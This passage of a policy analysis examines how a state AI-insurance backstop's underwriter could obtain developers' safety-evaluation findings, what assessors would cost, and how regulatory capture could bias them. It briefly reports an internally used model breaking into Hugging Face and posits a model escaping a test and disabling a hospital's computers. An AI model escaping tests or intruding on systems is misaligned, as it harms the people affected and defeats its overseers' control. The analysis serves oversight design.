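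Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of who receives which information. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw written reasoning. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, so its public report will have to omit the kind of system that broke into Hugging Face in July.

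### Could the findings reach an underwriter?

The terms these assessors have described do not name an insurer or a public underwriter as a recipient. An underwriter can read the public reports and ask the developer for the full versions. The developer can usually choose to share them, since the redactions protect its own secrets. If the developer refused, the underwriter could charge it the top rate, as it would for an untested model.

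Two existing practices could be extended to an underwriter. Under its agreement, Transluce will give its complete findings in confidence to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the assessment team. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved what non-public information METR could publish. A backstop could require every developer to send such a private report to the underwriter too.

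Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. But employees may hold back, as developers might with AISI, once the findings affect an insurance premium. The underwriter could reduce this problem by receiving test results and incident records but not notes of conversations, though it would then miss some warnings that only employees can give.

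Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access. The proposal could settle whether an evaluator may share its findings with an insurer, but a contract alone could not determine whether a plaintiff may demand them later.

### What happened to cyber investigations

In cyber insurance, fear of lawsuits can keep information from underwriters even when nobody forbids them to see it. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and the technical investigators whom companies hire after a breach. They found that lawyers trying to preserve privilege kept findings from the customer, as in Trout's example, discouraged recommendations for better security, and sometimes told investigators not to write a report at all. Insurers who paid for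 the investigations often could not learn from them which security measures had failed.

The lawyers had reason to be careful, because in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a report on a data breach, written by the security firm Mandiant, to customers suing over the breach. The bank's lawyers had overseen the investigation, but the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work and had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that Capital One would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit, so the Mandiant report was not protected work product.

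Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before they settle major claims. These reports would give underwriters much of the information that cyber insurers lacked. But if a policy requires a report after every serious incident, a court may well treat it as an ordinary business record that was never privileged. Developers' lawyers would then push for reports that contain as little as the policy allows.

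Removing names is a common way to make reporting safer. CSIS proposes an incident database modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots report mistakes to NASA and NASA removes identifying details. This could work for thousands of businesses that use AI agents, but with five frontier developers, a reader could often use the type of model or the date to guess which one had reported an incident. An underwriter setting each developer's premium would need the name anyway.

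### One incident report, two underwriters

Suppose a model escapes from a test in March and disables a hospital's computers. The developer's lawyers hire investigators, who write a report with a timeline based on the logs, a description of a security flaw that the developer has only partly fixed, and the lawyers' opinion on whether managers were negligent. The underwriter asks for the report before renewing the developer's cover in June, and the hospital sues in July. The table compares a federal agency with a private insurer acting as the state's agent, under present law.

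| Event | Federal agency | Private agent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hands over the report | The Trade Secrets Act binds the agency's staff | The agent's contract and ordinary trade secret law bind its staff |
| A rival asks for a copy | The agency can probably refuse under exemption 4 | FOIA does not generally reach the agent's own files, but it reaches copies sent to the government |
| The hospital demands the report in court | The developer has probably waived attorney-client privilege | The developer has probably waived attorney-client privilege |
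| A modelling firm needs the timeline | The agency needs legal authority and a strict contract | The agent needs the developer's consent |
| A reinsurer wants the whole file | The agency needs clear legal authority | The agent needs consent, and sharing may put privilege at further risk |
| The underwriter explains a higher premium | FOIA may reach the agency's own analysis | FOIA may reach any explanation sent to the government |

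The hospital's demand is the most serious threat to the developer. Most federal appeals courts reject "selective waiver", the idea that a company can show a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from a plaintiff. One accepted it in 1978. Work-product protection might survive the disclosure if the underwriter was not an opponent, but an agency that could also penalize the developer might count as one.

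The federal agency has one advantage over a private insurer. Under a federal rule of evidence, a company that gives a privileged document to a federal agency normally loses protection only for that document, not for others on the same subject. The rule does not cover documents given to a private insurer outside a court case.

A private agent's legal position also depends on its task. When an insurer is paying to defend a customer against a lawsuit, many courts treat the two as allies who can share privileged documents. An insurer deciding whether to renew a policy is only the other party to a sale. The lawyers' opinion might therefore stay privileged in the agent's claims file but lose that protection once a colleague used it to set the June premium. The agent would have to separate its claims and underwriting teams, even though claims are what underwriters most need to learn from.

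The developer could avoid much of this by submitting only the timeline and the description of the flaw. The hospital can probably obtain the facts in them anyway, and the underwriter can price the risk without a lawyer's opinion on negligence. The description would still need strict security, so the underwriter might read it at the developer's office and take no copy.

For a compulsory scheme, Congress could write a privilege rule like the one for banks, create a specific FOIA exemption, and state that the underwriter may use the records to set premiums. It could make contractors and reinsurers subject to criminal penalties for leaks. It could also bar the use of the underwriter's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, as federal law does for the National Transportation Safety Board's reports. The hospital could then use the logs and question the engineers, but it could not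 use the underwriter's conclusions about what went wrong.

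## Who has enough qualified people, and who would pay for them?

A legal right to read a developer's records is of little use without people who can understand them. Few organizations employ such people, most of whom could earn far more at the companies they would assess.

### Staff and budgets today

The table gives the latest available figures, with dashes for missing data.

| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Who pays | Firms covered |
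|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations | About $80 million | UK taxpayers | Leading developers, by agreement |
| CAISI | — | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | US taxpayers | Leading developers, by agreement |
| NRC | 2,802 | $971.5 million | Licensees 84%, taxpayers 16% | Operators of 95 large reactors, and many smaller licensees |
| FDIC bank supervision | — (5,386 posts in the whole agency) | $642.7 million | Banks | Thousands of banks |
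| FAA commercial space office | — | — | — | Launch companies |
| METR and Apollo Research | — (six people each inside one developer) | — | — | Developers that agree to it |
| Specialist AI insurers | — | — | Investors and customers | Mostly businesses that use AI |

The staff figure for AISI comes from AISI itself. The budget figure is an estimate based on ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), which put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, but it counted a loan that brought CAISI's total to about $15 million, so the two comparisons imply roughly the same budget for AISI.

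CAISI recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Transformer reported in July that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which suggests that the center has a few dozen. At the end of September, the *Careers at CAISSI* page from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described six small teams, none of which was hiring.

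The nuclear figures are for fiscal year 2026 and come from the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. The FDIC figure is the proposed 2026 budget of its Division of Risk Management Supervision, and Banking Dive reported the number of posts. The NRC assigns 1,380 staff to work on operating reactors, or about 15 for each large one. At that ratio, overseeing five AI developers would take about 73 people, but a reactor changes much less in a year than a developer's models do.

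### Pay and turnover

The AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. The institute can pay this much only by adding a "technical allowance" to civil service pay, which at the top level adds £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605. The post is also outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists.

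The highest of these salaries is worth about $195,000. The ordinary US federal scale in Washington stops at $195,200, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that has estimated the cost of properly equipping CAISI. CAISI can pay senior researchers more under special rules for scientific posts, but America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says federal pay scales stop at around $250,000.

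AI companies frequently pay new PhDs twice the pay limit for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times that limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. If the limit is $195,200, that is about $390,000 for new PhDs and at least $976,000 for senior researchers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that some AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages for what they call a "tour of duty".

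Company shares widen the pay gap. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and more than 400 times that when it went public in November 2026. A researcher who had to sell similar shares to become an underwriter would give up far more than salary.

The institutes have still attracted strong people. Transformer writes that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. But short stints are a problem for an underwriter, which needs staff who remember a developer's earlier incidents and promises. An underwriter with 100 specialists who each stay two years would have to replace 50 of them every year.

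Secondments have the same drawback. A US agency can borrow staff from universities and some other outside bodies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and other agencies can lend it staff without charge. The Institute for Progress considers these arrangements stopgaps that could not sustain even a small version of CAISI.

CAISI has also lost leaders for political reasons. In April 2026, the White House removed the agency's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned within months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. An agency of a few dozen people would find it hard to replace them.

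Experienced agencies lose people too. The FDIC's workforce fell from more than 6,300 at the end of 2024 to just over 5,000 a year later, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns* (2026). The division that oversees the largest and most complex banks lost more than a fifth of its staff.

### How many people would five developers need?

The estimate below assumes that the underwriter fully assesses six models a year from each of five developers, including models used only internally. Each assessment takes 12 specialists six weeks, and each specialist works 45 weeks a year. For comparison, INPO sent about 20 people to each nuclear site for an inspection of similar length. The underwriter also keeps six examiners inside each developer, the same number METR has at Anthropic.

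| Work | Calculation | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing new models | 30 assessments × 12 people × 6 weeks ÷ 45 weeks | 48 |
| Examiners inside developers | 5 developers × 6 people | 30 |
| Building tests, estimating losses and investigating incidents | One shared team | 22 |
| Total | | 100 |

The cost estimate follows the Institute for Progress's model for CAISI. It assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other running costs, with one support worker for every eight specialists. It adds 10 percent for other overheads, then another 10 percent for contractors and 8 percent for computing. The total is about $51 million a year. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

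| Change | Specialists | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $51 million |
| Computing costs double | 100 | $55 million |
| Twelve examiners inside each developer | 130 | $66 million |
| Specialists' salaries double | 100 | $71 million |
| Twice as many models, or twice as many people per assessment | 148 | $76 million |
| Specialists' salaries rise fivefold | 100 | $129 million |

The size of the team depends mostly on the number of assessments and how much work each one takes. If both doubled, the underwriter would need 244 specialists. The number of assessments depends on what counts as a new model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months. If the underwriter fully assessed only two models a year from each developer and relied on its examiners for the rest, it would need 68 specialists and about $35 million. The backstop's rules would therefore have to define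 "new model" before anyone could set the underwriter's budget.

If the state tries to match what senior researchers earn in industry, pay affects the total cost more than anything else. Khan likewise expects the cost of scarce experts to limit CAISI more than the cost of computing, since testing a model takes much less computing than training one. But the estimate allows only about $115,000 of computing per assessment. If a realistic test needed ten times as much computing, the total would rise to about $82 million.

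Five developers could easily afford $51 million a year, or about $10 million each. Whether the team is worth the cost depends on the risk. If the chance of losing the state's whole $100 billion layer is 1 in 10,000 a year, the team costs about five times the expected loss. If the chance is 1 in 100, the team would pay for itself by reducing the risk by about 5 percent.

Finding the people would be harder. The estimate includes about as many specialists as AISI employs for all its technical work. The US budget request for 2027 includes 34 new posts for AI work across the programme that contains CAISI, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). A specialist insurer would first need to raise more money. AIUC launched with $15 million, which would pay for this team for about 15 weeks.

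### Could AI tools do some of the work?

The records of a model's test runs can fill hundreds of pages. AI tools can do much of the first reading and help write new tests. AISI's job advertisement mentions willingness to use such tools in daily work, and OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation suggests using AI to expand independent assessment.

If these tools halved the work in each assessment, the underwriter would need 24 assessors instead of 48, and its total cost would fall to about $39 million. But developers use AI to speed up their own work. If that let them release twice as many models, the underwriter would need 48 assessors again.

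The most capable tools would also come from the companies the underwriter was assessing. A developer could change or withdraw a model that the underwriter relied on, and a British underwriter could lose access if the US imposed another export ban like last summer's. Using one developer's online service to analyse a rival's records would send the rival's secrets to a competitor.

A model might also miss the same problems as the model it checks, particularly if one company trained both. Using a second company's model helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 10 percent of dangerous actions, together they miss 1 percent when their errors are unrelated, but still 10 percent when they miss the same actions.

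The underwriter could run open-weight models on its own computers, which would protect secrets and prevent a developer from cutting off access. But these models trail the frontier by some months, so they might miss the newest techniques. People could also check a random sample of the AI tool's work. If the tool cleared 10,000 records and people reread 300 of them without finding a problem, it could still have missed as many as about 100 problems, at the 95 percent confidence level. That would be a good result for a customer-service agent, but an underwriter for a catastrophe backstop is looking for very rare events.

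### Appropriations

A legislature can pay for the underwriter out of taxes, which is how AISI and CAISI are funded. The underwriter would then not depend on developers for money, and it could examine open-weight models from companies that would never pay a fee.

The weakness of a federal underwriter is that its budget would depend on yearly politics. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for the work the administration has given it, more than five times its current budget. In the summer of 2026, Representative Obernolte proposed raising CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. FedScoop reported that he said nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. According to Transformer, a House rule limited the bill to $20 million. An underwriter funded the same way could lose staff after a few years without a serious incident.

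### Fees on the assessed firms

Congress requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from certain excluded activities. The NRC charges by the hour for work on each company and spreads most other costs through annual fees. For 2026, it proposed to collect $189.4 million from hourly and other service charges and $630.3 million from annual fees, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). The final hourly rate is $337, and a power reactor's annual fee is about $5.55 million (PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*).

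At that hourly rate and 40 hours a week, a six-week assessment by 12 people would cost a developer about $970,000. Thirty assessments would bring in $29 million of the estimated $51 million. The five developers would share the other $22 million through annual fees of $4.4 million each. A developer that released more models would pay more, which is reasonable because it would create more work.

With so few payers, the underwriter would depend heavily on each one. If one of the five developers closed or moved abroad, the annual fee for each of the other four would rise by a quarter, to $5.5 million. When one of 95 nuclear reactors closes, the fees for the others have to rise by only about 1 percent. A developer that supplied a fifth of the underwriter's income might also expect more lenient treatment.

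Fees also don't cover all the work. In 2026 the NRC received about $153 million from taxpayers for activities excluded from its fees, which include preparing rules for advanced reactors and some security and international work. An AI underwriter would need tax money to study foreign and open-weight models, because their developers might not be part of the scheme.

Fees don't protect an agency from staff cuts either. Licensees pay most of the NRC's costs, but its 2027 budget request would cut 196 posts, or 7 percent. Banks fund the FDIC, but it still planned to cut its authorized staff by nearly 20 percent, according to its acting chairman's statement, *2026 FDIC Operating Budget* (Hill, 2025). A law creating an AI underwriter could give it an income and also require it to keep a minimum number of specialists.

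### A federally funded research centre

The US government also sponsors research centres that outside organizations run under long-term agreements. These centres can pay more than the civil service and keep a team together for decades. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit whose commercial work is restricted, runs one that advises the government on satellites and rocket launches. Carnegie Mellon University runs another, the Software Engineering Institute, for the Defense Department, with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

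The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar AI laboratory for the Commerce Department. A first version would have dozens of researchers and support staff, about as many as the team estimated above, and would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation thinks the freedom to publish important research would attract people even though the laboratory could not pay as much as industry. An underwriting team would have less of this appeal, because it would have to keep much of its work unpublished to protect developers' secrets.

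Such a centre also takes a long time to set up, with recent ones taking about 18 months from the first announcement. At the pace Trout and colleagues estimate, AI agents would by then be able to complete tasks more than 20 times as long. A sponsor can also manage a centre badly. The federation describes complaints of micromanagement at the Energy Department's laboratories, centres that took on work beyond their original purpose, and agencies that renewed contracts without properly considering alternatives.

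Congress would still have to fund a research centre through appropriations or fees. Federal rules also require the sponsoring agency to have enough expertise to evaluate the centre's work, so the government would need some specialists of its own to check the centre's assessments and decide what each developer should pay.

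## Which assessors would have reason to shade their judgment?

An assessor with enough money and staff could still go easy on a developer. The developer may be paying for the assessment. The assessor's staff may hope to work for the developer later, or may need its help to understand its models. If the assessor works for a government, that government may want the AI industry to grow.

Regulatory capture means a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. It doesn't require bribery, and one lenient decision doesn't prove it. Honest assessors should err in both directions, while captured assessors err mostly in the company's favour. Some leniency is just temperament. Beyhagdi, Chae and colleagues (2026) found lasting differences in strictness between individual US bank examiners.

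The double rating suggested earlier for bank-style examiners could reveal such a lean. Suppose the second team gives the developer a worse result in at least nine of ten cases. If differences were equally likely to go either way, that would happen about 1 percent of the time, so the two teams almost certainly judge differently. The comparison would not show why, because a developer that hands over only its best results can mislead even an assessor who is trying to be fair.

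### When the assessed company pays

The best evidence on how payment affects assessors' judgment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a market in which a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees. Taking and analysing the samples properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

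The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They changed the rules for about half of the plants, chosen at random.

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which remeasured a random 20 percent |
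| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the usual system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention, and honest mistakes would not cluster there. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

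About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Duflo and her co-authors introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The central fund held money raised for the study, so the experiment also did not test whether companies that paid into a fund could together pressure whoever ran it. A fund that developers paid into would still stop each of them from rewarding its own assessor.

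An AI underwriter could copy the repeat measurements, which the researchers called backchecks. Based on the earlier staffing estimate, repeating 20 percent of its assessments would take about ten more specialists. An assessor would have an 80 percent chance of avoiding a backcheck after shading one report, and a 33 percent chance of avoiding backchecks on all five after shading five. The team repeating an assessment would need the same version of the model that the first team tested, because the developer might have changed it since.

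Backchecks work only for things someone can measure twice. In Gujarat, the engineers usually returned within a couple of weeks and sampled the same chimney. An AI team could repeat a hacking test or time how long it takes to get past a safeguard. It could not remeasure the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss, so an assessor who wanted to help a developer would have the most freedom in the judgments that most affect the premium.

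### Who should choose the verifiers?

The bills that would create independent verification organizations (IVOs) mostly keep the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them, as Weil (2026) objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to grade leniently, and a developer can shop around for a lenient one, so competition between verifiers would lower standards.

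Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, compares IVOs to credit-rating agencies, as Zeltser did with AIUC. Research cited by Duflo and colleagues supports the comparison. One study looked at companies rated both by an agency they paid and by one that investors paid. The gap between the two ratings was wider when the company-paid agency probably had more business to lose.

Supporters of IVOs answer that the government would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that graded too leniently. Weil replies that a government able to second-guess verifiers' technical judgments would have much less need for them.

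CSIS defends the IVO model, arguing that IVOs would hold a public licence, whereas nobody supervised the rating agencies, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar IVO staff from working for the companies they verify or owning shares in them. Ohio's bill would also cancel the legal benefits of any verification that a developer obtained through misrepresentation. An insurer that relied on an IVO's findings would still have its own money at risk. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO idea, funded the CSIS paper. CSIS discloses this conflict of interest, and its argument may still be right, but the paper deserves a careful reading because of it.

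The reply only partly answers Weil. A ban on shareholdings stops an employee from profiting when a developer's share price rises, but the verifier still loses its fee if the developer hires someone else next year. Gujarat had similar safeguards on paper, but auditors still filed false reports. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed such reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. American authorities might enforce their licences better, but the licence alone is weak protection.

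Legislators could keep the IVOs but change who picks them. The licensing body could assign an IVO to each developer at random and pay the IVO a fixed fee from a common fund. Connecticut's pilot, which starts in July 2027, allows up to five IVOs. That is enough for random assignment, although five IVOs and a few developers would soon know one another well.

Weil would rather have insurers verify safety, because they pay when they are wrong. He points out that Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who needed honest advice about electricity. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but he thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt. A rogue AI model could hurt people who never bought anything from its developer, so customers would not demand enough safety to protect them.

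Weil accepts that his argument applies only to losses an insurer could pay. For an extreme catastrophe, he writes, insurers would have "no more at stake than a paid auditor". A state backstop exists to cover such catastrophic losses. He would therefore also make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

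### When assessors may want a job at the company

People often move between a regulator and the companies it oversees, a pattern critics call the revolving door. An examiner who hopes to join a developer might write mild reports to please it, or demanding ones to show how well they understand its problems. Research on bank supervision offers some support for both possibilities.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used about 34,000 online CVs of current and former US bank regulators. It found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was heavy, whereas fewer should leave at such times if they were trading leniency for jobs. The researchers think this fits a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which banks hire people who have learned complicated rules. The danger would then be needlessly complex rules rather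 than lenient ones.

The study acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. Heavy enforcement also makes banks want more compliance staff, so departures could rise even if some examiners were doing favours. The study does show that regulators are hard to retain. About 88 percent of those who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later, and the best educated left soonest.

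Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, studied how regulators behave while still in government. US law bars senior federal employees from contacting their former agency on official matters for a year after they leave. The ban applies only above a salary threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. In 33 agencies, including the FDIC, unusually many employees earned just under that threshold. The researchers estimate that about half the staff of these agencies respond to the limit, giving up an average of $6,400 in pay to keep their job options outside government open.

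Their best evidence on leniency comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was exempt from the ban until 2013. After that, the commission's lawyers above the salary limit had worse prospects outside government, and they stepped up enforcement. This is closer to a test of cause and effect than the CVs are, because the rule changed the lawyers' prospects while their job stayed the same. The two studies can both be right, because banks may value tough examiners for their knowledge even though some officials soften their decisions to protect a future career.

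*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* reports that financial firms' shares rose an average of 0.6 percent relative to their industry on the day the firms announced hiring a former regulator. The rise doesn't show whether investors expected favours from the agency or just a more capable executive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that restrictions should vary with the agency a person leaves and the job they take.

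Kalmenovitz and his co-authors also modeled the effects of different rules. Extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5 percent. Doubling the chance that an agency catches and reprimands lenient officials would halve leniency, but would shrink the supply of recruits by 4.1 percent. The model reflects ordinary federal careers, and the pay gap between government and AI companies is much larger, so both the temptation to be lenient and the loss of recruits could be greater. Still, the results suggest that an AI underwriter should put more effort into checking reports than lengthening the ban.

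Recruits from industry pose a similar problem. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2023), in *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, studied the boards of national supervisors. They found that before the euro area centralized bank supervision, banks had less capital and grew faster where former financial executives sat on the supervisor's board. That pattern suggests leniency, though countries with fast-growing banks may also be more likely to appoint bankers.

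Favouritism toward a former employer fades over time, according to McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*. An AI underwriter could therefore bar new recruits from assessing their former employer for a few years. This would be a serious drawback in a small field. If 40 of the underwriter's 100 specialists had recently left the same developer, only 60 could assess that developer.

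Rotating examiners is another possible safeguard. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that GAO urged the FDIC in a letter to move certain case managers between banks periodically. GAO had found in 2024 that the FDIC did not require this, and warned that staying too long could compromise the case managers' independence. But rotation also removes examiners who know the company's past incidents, so an AI underwriter might, for example, replace two of its six examiners at a developer each year rather than all six at once.

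### When the assessor needs the company's expertise

An assessor who isn't paid by a company and doesn't plan to work there can still depend on it to explain its technology. The FAA, which licenses rocket launches and certifies aircraft, depends on Boeing in this way. It authorizes some Boeing employees, whom Boeing still pays, to check on the FAA's behalf that designs comply with federal rules.

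The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny, and most pilots didn't know the software existed.

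The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which Democratic staff published in 2020, blames regulatory capture. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, though federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic". Four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2013 another representative agreed to a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid extra certification work and pilot training.

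In Boeing's own 2016 survey of these representatives, 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it, which suggests why they might have kept quiet. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing, including on lightning protection for the 787.

The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, put more weight on the FAA's poor understanding. It concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an old aircraft design. The OIG agreed with the committee that the certification system did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

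Ignorance and capture are hard to separate in this case, because the FAA's ignorance came partly from what Boeing's employees chose to tell it. FAA engineers who never saw the 10-second result could make an honest mistake that favored Boeing, but managers who overruled their own experts had already heard the objections. An AI underwriter would need to give its engineers a right to raw test results to address the first problem, and keep a written record of every decision its managers reverse to address the second.

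The crashes did not end the FAA's dependence on Boeing. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. In July 2026, after an eight-month safety review, the FAA restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 planes (Walsh 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). These certificates cover individual planes as they leave the factory, which are much easier to check than a new design.

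An AI underwriter would probably depend on developers at least as much. Developers would choose which internal results to mention, suggest how to test their newest models, and supply the AI tools that help read the records. The underwriter could reduce this dependence by running some tests that the developer had not helped design, even if those tests were cruder.

### When the government wants the industry to grow

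The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the nuclear industry until 1974, when Congress split it up because it had decided that one agency should not do both. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety regulation, and research and promotion eventually passed to the Energy Department.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to approve reactors faster. It gives the agency at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and enforces that limit by capping the hourly fees the NRC can recover. It also tells the agency to reconsider its radiation standards and rewrite its regulations. For designs the Energy or Defense Department has already tested, the NRC is to look only at risks those departments have not addressed. That gives a department that promotes nuclear power some influence over what the safety regulator examines.

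The case for reform is serious. According to the order, only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. The public blames a regulator for an accident but rarely for a plant that was never built, so its staff have a reason to shade their judgment toward too much caution. Extra caution has a downside, since power stations that burn coal or gas cause harm every day. Congress had similar concerns in 2024, when both parties backed a law telling the NRC to license efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. But since 2012 the NRC has also licensed about a dozen reactors that companies have not finished, mostly because of cost, so slow regulation explains only part of the decline.

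Critics worry more about what happened to the commissioners. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. The law that created the NRC allows removal for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The threat of dismissal can affect any decision without outsiders being able to tell, whereas a deadline is public and applies to every application. The arguments for faster licensing therefore justify deadlines much better than they do removing commissioners at will.

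Neither measure proves that the NRC has approved anything unsafe. A quick approval may be sound, and serious accidents are so rare that a decline in standards could go unnoticed for decades. The same would be true of an AI underwriter. If a president dismissed its director after a developer complained about a premium, the next director might charge less, and there would be no claims to show whether the new premium was too low.

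Governments have other interests in AI companies. In July 2025 the British government signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covers possible investment in British data centres and sharing technical information with AISI. The same month, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A government customer has reason to want safe models, and it may learn a lot about them. But a finding that forced a developer to withdraw a model could disrupt the government's work.

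Owning shares in a developer would create a stronger conflict of interest. The US government agreed in August 2025 to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. If it owned the same share of an AI developer worth $1 trillion, and a bad safety grade cut the developer's value by 2 percent, the government would lose $2 billion on paper. The downgrade in the earlier rating example brought in only about $19 million a year in extra premium. A finance ministry comparing the two figures would have a strong reason to prefer the better grade.

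China's March 2026 guidelines combine promoting AI with insuring it most openly. According to CSIS, the state-controlled People's Insurance Company of China already sells cover for copyright and reputation claims over AI-generated content. Its money is at risk like any other insurer's, but the state may accept losses to speed up AI adoption, in which case retaining losses would not discipline its underwriting.

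Political pressure can also make an assessor harsher, since a government in dispute with a developer might welcome a bad grade. Fixed terms of office, a budget that ministers can't cut in retaliation and a right of appeal would protect against both kinds of pressure.

### How the pressures fall on each candidate

The table compares the candidates as they work now or as legislators have proposed them.

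| Candidate | Payment by developers | Future jobs | Dependence on developers' knowledge | Government pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes | None, taxpayers pay | Strong, because of the difference in pay | Strong while access is voluntary | Strong, since they sit inside ministries |
| A dedicated regulator | Indirect, through compulsory fees | Strong | Moderate with a legal right to records | Depends on how well the law protects its leaders |
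| Resident examiners | Indirect, through the agency's fees | Strong, and they meet possible employers daily | Moderate, since they can see more for themselves | The same as for their agency |
| Insurers acting for the state | None, the state pays | Weak | Strong | Moderate, through the contract |
| Specialist AI insurers | Direct, through premiums and sometimes certification | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
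| Catastrophe modelling firms | Usually none, insurers or the state pay | Weak | Strong for the hazard, weaker for the damage | Moderate if the state is a large customer |
| Licensed IVOs | Direct under current bills | Strong | Strong | Moderate, through the licence |
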